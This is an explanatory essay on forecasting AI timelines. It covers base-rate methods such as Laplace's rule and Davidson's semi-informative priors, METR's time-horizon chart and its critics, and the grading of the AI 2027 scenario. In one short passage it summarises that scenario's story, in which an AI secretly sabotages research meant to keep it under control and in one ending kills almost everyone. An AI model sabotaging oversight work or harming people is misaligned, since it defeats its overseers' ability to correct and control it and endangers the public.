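The tournament's AGI question for 2030 has the same imbalance. If Bostrom says by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts' 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. This second outcome would barely count against the experts, even though their forecast would score worse.

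### How much four milestones can show

The experts gave each of the four AI milestones between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so if the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts' view of AI progress about 65 times as much as the superforecasters'.

But the questions were not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and that one surprise could have produced all four results. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size used for Kahn and Wiener's list gives 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio falls from 65 to about 5. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the four questions count as one, and the ratio is about 2.8. These figures are rough because nobody knows the true correlation,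 but they suggest that the milestones are moderate evidence for the experts on AI benchmarks and weaker evidence on other subjects, such as economic growth.

In a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, participants overestimated AI systems' scores on some benchmarks but predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. The tournament's mistakes on AI therefore can't be corrected just by moving every AI forecast earlier.

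When the Forecasting Research Institute published its scores, it was also preparing a panel to ask experts about AI progress repeatedly. If the same people answer each time, a change in the median shows that they have changed their minds. So many experts left the tournament that a change in its median could also have come from different people answering.

### A base rate for something that has never happened

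In 2021, Tom Davidson used "AGI" to mean programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Nobody had built such programs in 70 years of AI research. Dividing successes by attempts gives a base rate of 0/70, which can't be right, because by the same reasoning no new technology would ever arrive.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative for events about which one knows nothing except how often they have happened. Suppose each year brings the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less plausible. Averaging over all the values that remain gives a chance of success on the next trial of

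1/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. People usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, that it will arrive in the next year.

Over ten years, the chance of continued failure is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, or about 88%. The chance of success within ten years is therefore about 12%.

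This is only a starting point, because it ignores everything people know about AI except its age. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance next year has to move the odds from 1 to 71 to 1 to 1. That requires evidence that is 71 times as likely if AGI is coming next year as if it isn't. Such evidence could exist, but the forecaster should be able to identify it.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, found a serious flaw in the rule, which gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Commenting on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth researchers were in fact very optimistic. They thought ten people could make a significant advance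 in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Davidson replied that they would still have been wrong to be so confident. Even on a list of unusually quick and dramatic technological advances, the average time to success was more than 50 years.

Laplace's rule also gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever counts as a trial, so if each day is a trial, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving on the first day. Sempere noted that the unit stops mattering after enough time has passed. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 12.5% chance for the next ten years if trials are days and 12.3% if they are years. But Davidson thought the early probabilities showed that something was wrong with the rule itself.

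### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. This chance should reflect how hard the technology would have looked at the outset, judging by similar cases. For AGI, the cases he considered were ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and technologies that had transformed work and society. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The forecaster also chooses a starting date, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate.

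In the simplest version, if the first-year chance is 1/*X*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. After 70 failures, the results are:

| Chance in the first year | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The first-year chance matters more than the 70 years of failure. If that chance is 1 in 300, those failures lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370, because a forecaster who expected the work to take centuries learns little from seven decades without success.

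A higher first-year chance can lead to a lower estimate now if the forecaster also thinks AGI may be impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise used Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance at 1 in 2. Under the rule, 70 years in a row without AGI have a probability of only 1/71, so the forecaster should now be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and give it a less than 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100 instead, the 70 years without AGI are not surprising, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 30%, and the chance of AGI within ten years is about 4%. Davidson used a similar example to argue against Laplace's rule.

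Sempere worried that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice, because people know AGI is a very ambitious goal partly from having failed to reach it. Davidson accepted that hindsight might have influenced the range of first-year chances, making the estimates too low. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, rejected the method, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the chance of success on that trial would give no information about later ones. Davidson did not believe that AI research consists of separate attempts with equal chances, but he argued that the method still gives a reasonable spread of possible dates and that the answer depends mainly on the chosen inputs.

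### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if a field is growing. Davidson therefore also counted trials by the total work done by AI researchers and by the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. In these versions, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total. His estimates in 2021 of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 were:

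| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates rise because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which would mean more trials each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power has doubled 40 times since AI research began and will double another 20 times in the next ten years. Counting each doubling as a trial, Laplace's rule gives 20/61, or 33%, where counting years gave 12%. The forecast now depends on whether the growth continues, because if computing power doubles only five times in those ten years, the chance is 5/46, or 11%.

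Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He chose the weights by intuition. He also deliberately left out how capable AI systems were in 2021, so he did not intend the 8% as a complete forecast.

### Failed predictions or growing computers

Tournament participants who disagreed about AI also disagreed about which past cases to compare it with. McCluskey thought many superforecasters saw AI as overhyped for 75 years and always about 30 years away. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of failed or contradictory predictions of when AI would arrive would support that view. The sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than people had predicted.

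On the other side, one team noted in its summary that computers' ability to process data had been improving for 78 years. Some members thought that even a fraction of that improvement would produce far more powerful machines within a couple of decades.

A forecaster can use both classes for different purposes. A record of failed predictions helps to judge how far to trust someone who announces a date, and a computing trend helps to estimate how much processing power will be available by that date, though not how much AGI needs.

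Forecasters need to choose the members of a reference class without looking at how they turned out, or they will bias the base rate. "Failed AI predictions" breaks this rule because every member failed by definition. The fair class is every dated prediction about AI whose date has passed, including the State of AI Report's one-year predictions, about half of which came true. "Computing trends that continued" has the opposite bias, and should be widened to include trends that once looked equally steady but later stopped.

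If several classes pass this test, forecasters can check which would have done best on similar earlier questions that nobody used to choose the classes. Suppose one class gives AGI a 12% chance within ten years and the other gives 33%. With equal trust in both, the estimate is about 22%. If the second did better on the earlier questions by a factor of five, the estimate rises to about 29%.

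## METR's time-horizon chart: will a trend continue?

Since 2025, forecasters have had a trend in AI capabilities to work from, as well as the older trend in computing power. METR, a nonprofit, ranks AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The AI Futures Project bases its timelines partly on METR's chart.

### How METR makes the chart

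METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind the chart. METR uses more than a hundred tasks with results a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

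Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results to predict the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and also publishes an 80% horizon.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. On a curve of METR's kind, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *k* is about 0.58 for this model, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

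| Length of task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because generative AI's main weakness is unreliability. On the same curve, the success rate would reach 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

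A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI takes to do them, and an AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours in METR's original measurements, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

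### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The first is from *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the last is from Marcus.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
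| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to the chart) | 16 hours |

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, about six and a half months. Horizons grew faster in 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half months according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

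On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged her forecast much too low because METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean Opus 4.6 was hardly better than its predecessor, while the high end would mean the horizon had grown thirteenfold in two and a half months. The interval is so wide because the model solved most of METR's tasks, including some of the hardest, so there were few failures to show where its ability ended. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

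Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few hard tasks are left. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The doubling time is more secure than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would be wrong if METR's stronger experts did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether they did. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*,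 criticises the sample of experts as very small and biased.

Even if the chart's slope is correct, each doubling of the time horizon can require a different amount of improvement in AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

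METR has responded by adding tasks and trying other measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

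The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes another measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget above which a human improves something more cheaply than an AI does. In a public contest to train a small language model faster, six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 to gain 1% in speed, so even the best model was competitive only for small improvements.

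### Extrapolating to a work-month

Forecasters often extend the chart to tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. That is ten times 16 hours, and since 2^3.3 is about 10, it takes 3.3 more doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours takes about 7. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the dates are:

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
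| One work-month | June 2027 | April 2028 | 10 months |
| One work-year | September 2028 | June 2030 | 21 months |

The two columns differ by three months for every doubling still needed, so the choice of doubling time matters more for distant targets. An error in the starting value moves every date in each column by the same amount. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter, the dates move later by 1.2 doublings, which is about five months in the first column and eight in the second. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another 8 or 14 months, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon.

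All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Redwood Research thinks doublings should eventually get easier, because an AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length. In that case, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

### Why a work-month may not replace a worker

An AI with a one-month horizon would complete half of METR-style tasks that take an expert a month, but an employee's month is mostly other kinds of work. METR's experts start each task with no more background than a new hire or a freelancer, so the tasks don't test what an employee learns over years about a project and the people on it. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic score. Witkin adds that they require no coordination with others, and that few penalise mistakes or limit resources.

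METR rated its tasks for such complications on a "messiness" scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

A month of work can consist of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. An AI with a short time horizon might therefore take over much of a job that consists of separate tasks. Even an AI with a much longer horizon might be unable to manage a project whose goals keep changing.

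### An exponential and an S-curve look alike at first

Nothing can grow exponentially forever, so people often respond to METR's chart by saying that the trend will become an S-curve, which rises like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The useful question is how high that ceiling is, which is very hard to estimate from early data.

Let *E* be the value on an exponential and *K* the ceiling. The matching S-curve, called a logistic curve, has the value

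*L* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*).

So *L* is below *E* by exactly the fraction *L*/*K*. When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential, and its growth rate is also 1% lower. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and shows the result after the exponential has doubled four times.

| Ceiling | Gap below the exponential now | Horizon later |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 50% | 30 hours |
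| 160 hours | 10% | 102 hours |
| 1,600 hours | 1% | 223 hours |
| None | 0% | 256 hours |

A ceiling of 32 hours would already have halved the growth rate, which people should be able to notice. A ceiling of 160 hours would have reduced it by only 10%, and one of 1,600 hours by 1%. Nobody can detect differences that small when the confidence interval for a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's data are therefore evidence against a very close ceiling, but they can't show whether a ceiling is at 160 hours or 1,600.

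Sandberg, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) found more generally, in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, that S-curves often fit past data very well but predict poorly unless the data already include the turn from accelerating to slowing growth. METR avoids fitting an S-curve because small changes in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

### The Wharton forecast

In early 2026 a team from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, fitted an exponential, an S-curve and a more flexible curve to the data from METR's original study. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the team concluded that a plateau in AI's abilities was plausible.

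The next model released was above their projected curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, ranks their forecast first among premature predictions of a slowdown. Official forecasts of solar power come second. Year after year, they showed new installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates come third, having repeatedly shown the decline slowing.

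Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often predicted slowdowns fail to happen. His essay also includes a case where predicting a plateau at the right time would have been correct. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

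The new model showed that the Wharton team's particular curve was wrong, but AI's abilities may still level off at some higher point. The curve's failure is also some reason to distrust the next ceiling anyone derives from the same kind of data.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander suggests a rule for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. If the trend has lasted *t* years, it has an even chance of lasting at least *t* more.

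The rule follows from assuming that we see the trend at a random point in its life. Let *f* be the fraction of its life that is already over, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The trend's whole life is then *t*/*f* years, and it will last at least *s* more years if *f* is less than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is

*t* / (*t* + *s*),

which is one half when *s* equals *t*. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so it has a 22% chance of ending sooner.

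Like Laplace's rule, this rule turns a record of uneventful years into a probability, and it has a similar weakness because the result depends on when the record is taken to start. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that began around 2024, it is about three years old, and the chance that it ends within two years rises to 40%. The rule also counts any change of pace, including a speed-up, as the end of the trend.

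The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. METR's chart became famous because the trend had already lasted for years, and people may pay the most attention to a trend when something about it seems about to change.

Forecasters who know what drives a trend should use that knowledge instead of the rule. The rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, but we know that people don't live that long. Similarly, an epidemic has to slow down when few people are left to infect. For AI, forecasters can study how fast companies can build and pay for data centres. Alexander reports that forecasters who have studied this think growth could continue at the current rate for another few years, which is a better guide than the seven years the rule gives.

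The trend will probably hold best on work that is easy to check. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks. Horizons should therefore be longer on such work than on work that is hard to check.

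### Longer horizons on easily checked tasks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He put this horizon at around 20 times the one on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only about 4 times as long.

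On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep revising its program until it passes, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research problem that people had already worked hard to optimise, it made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

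The level of a horizon therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a different set of machine-learning problems and puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's value. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is closer to METR's.

Greenblatt thinks easily checked tasks make up only a small part of today's AI research, because most experiments are expensive or require judgement. But the results surprised him enough that he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%.

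### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI. The 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argued that AI research has diminishing returns, but the data on horizons matter whether or not he is right about that.

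Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's experts are new to each project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. Adjusting for that would reduce the gaps to factors of about four and three. In March, Greenblatt had estimated that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than METR's, and that this difference did not seem to be growing rapidly.

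METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam also compared the companies' data with horizons that forecasters had inferred from general ability scores. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison mixes two companies' models, but it shows that the size of the gap depends partly on the extrapolation Naam criticises.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend. It equals about five doublings, so real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark at four months per doubling, and 35 months behind at seven. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening because horizons are growing much more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

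OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table come from drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
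| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. Its doubling time of five months is within the range of METR's estimates. On these figures, OpenAI's agents improved quickly at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. The 80% values are less certain than the 50% values because they are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

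An average success rate also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those for launching runs and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. If failures on a few kinds of work hold down the success rate at every task length, the 80% horizon could stay short for a long time and then rise quickly once models overcome those failures. The horizon could also stay short because the remaining work needs judgement that current training doesn't teach.

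OpenAI's next figures will help show whether the 50% horizon is still growing. If it keeps doubling every five months, agents should complete half of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks by about May 2027.

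## AI 2027: grading a scenario before its end date

METR's chart tracks one measure of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted dozens of things, from benchmark scores and company revenue to Chinese espionage, and gave most of them a month or a season. The first predictions were for mid-2025, so people could start grading the scenario within months of its publication that April.

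### What the scenario predicted and what its authors believed

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Until the end of 2026, its AI mainly gets better at coding and speeds up the company's own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's best models in February 2027, and over the rest of that year each AI helps build a better one.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
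| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research, but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

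OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with some luck, keeps control.

The AI 2027 team was not confident in these dates. The scenario's original first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, said that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that their median for AGI was somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the whole story by a year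 would have taken a lot of work.

People took the scenario seriously partly because of an earlier one. In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", and according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), its successes convinced him that he was good at this kind of forecasting. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason step by step in text, that companies would use more computing power for each answer, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He also got many things wrong, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. The post is good evidence that Kokotajlo could predict the direction of AI over five years. But it is only one document, and it became well known because many of its predictions came true. It also stopped in 2026, before the stage at which AI takes over AI research,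 so it can't show that he is good at predicting that stage.

### Why a detailed story is less likely than its outline

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely, because all the details have to be right together. Suppose someone gives a superhuman coder in 2027 a 20% chance, then adds four details that each have a 50% chance if the earlier ones are right. The full story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or about 1%. AI 2027, for example, had to give the AI in its story specific goals, and Lifland thinks the team gave its choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. The forecast about dates could still be right if the AI turns out to have other goals.

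Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland imagines a world in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option would leave it out, even though it has a 63% chance of happening at least once over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027.

The same method makes a chain of events finish too early, as readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) pointed out. Suppose a project has four steps, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of 6 and a 20% chance of 18. A writer who gives each step its most likely length will say the project takes a year. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing that fast is only 1 in 16, and the average is almost 28 months. Lifland replied that the authors had not followed this method strictly. They called 2027 their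 mode because they thought it was about the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, by any route.

### The original timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in two ways when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their demanding definition requires that an AI company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

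The simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and asks how many doublings would reach the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic put that at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at 10 years. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would then stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the first two cases give:

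| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the whole period to account for AI helping with the research. Repeating this calculation many times with different values for most of the inputs produces a range of dates.

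The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The table shows median forecast dates for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets.

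| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch forecast a later date largely because it estimated longer gaps. For example, its forecasters thought AI would need 18 months of progress to learn to work without outside feedback, while Lifland estimated 6 months and Jurkovic 3.

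### titotal's criticisms and the corrections

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection concerned the version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029 whatever its starting value, even if that is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

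In its December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. This deals with the nanosecond example, but not with the uncertainty about the 10%. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45. The original model allowed no uncertainty in this number, and the group later agreed that it had not argued well for faster-than-exponential growth. It still expects such growth, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time cannot produce.

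Another objection led the group to a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The gain over normal speed should have grown from 0.1 to 7.5, giving a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated between the multipliers 1.1 and 8.5 and got 3.06, so the modeled research sped up much too early. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

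titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other had reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The group agreed that many curves fit the data. It also conceded that a widely shared graph of the scenario's trend had not come from its model. It later found that the curve on the graph contained an error of its own.

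After all the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. A shift of 27 months is large for a model whose first answer was only 28 months away. But Lifland's overall median had been 2030 from the start, because he had added time for mistakes he didn't know about. His judgement held up better than the model, though the corrected model still left 2027 as a serious possibility. (titotal also argued that people should not base life decisions on such models, which is a separate question.)

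### Measuring the pace of progress

In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* reported that the scenario's predictions for August had more or less come true by the end of September, about a month late. Because August was only four or five months after the scenario's publication, that delay means progress took about 25% longer than predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in January 2027 would happen around June 2027.

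The AI Futures Project turned this idea into a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the multiplier for this measure was about one third.

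A pace can be converted into a date by dividing the time from publication to the scenario's date by that pace. The group counts from the start of April 2025 and puts full coding automation in the scenario at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At a pace of 75%, those 21 months become 28, which moves full coding automation to around the end of July 2027.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
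|---|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. In February 2026 the group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved its estimates at the 65% pace to mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

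### The February and August grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. The individual results varied widely:

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
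| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Even a forecast of a benchmark score can be hard to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025, but that result came from letting the model make many attempts at once and submitting the best. Readers disagreed about whether the score should count.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction one uses. METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph.

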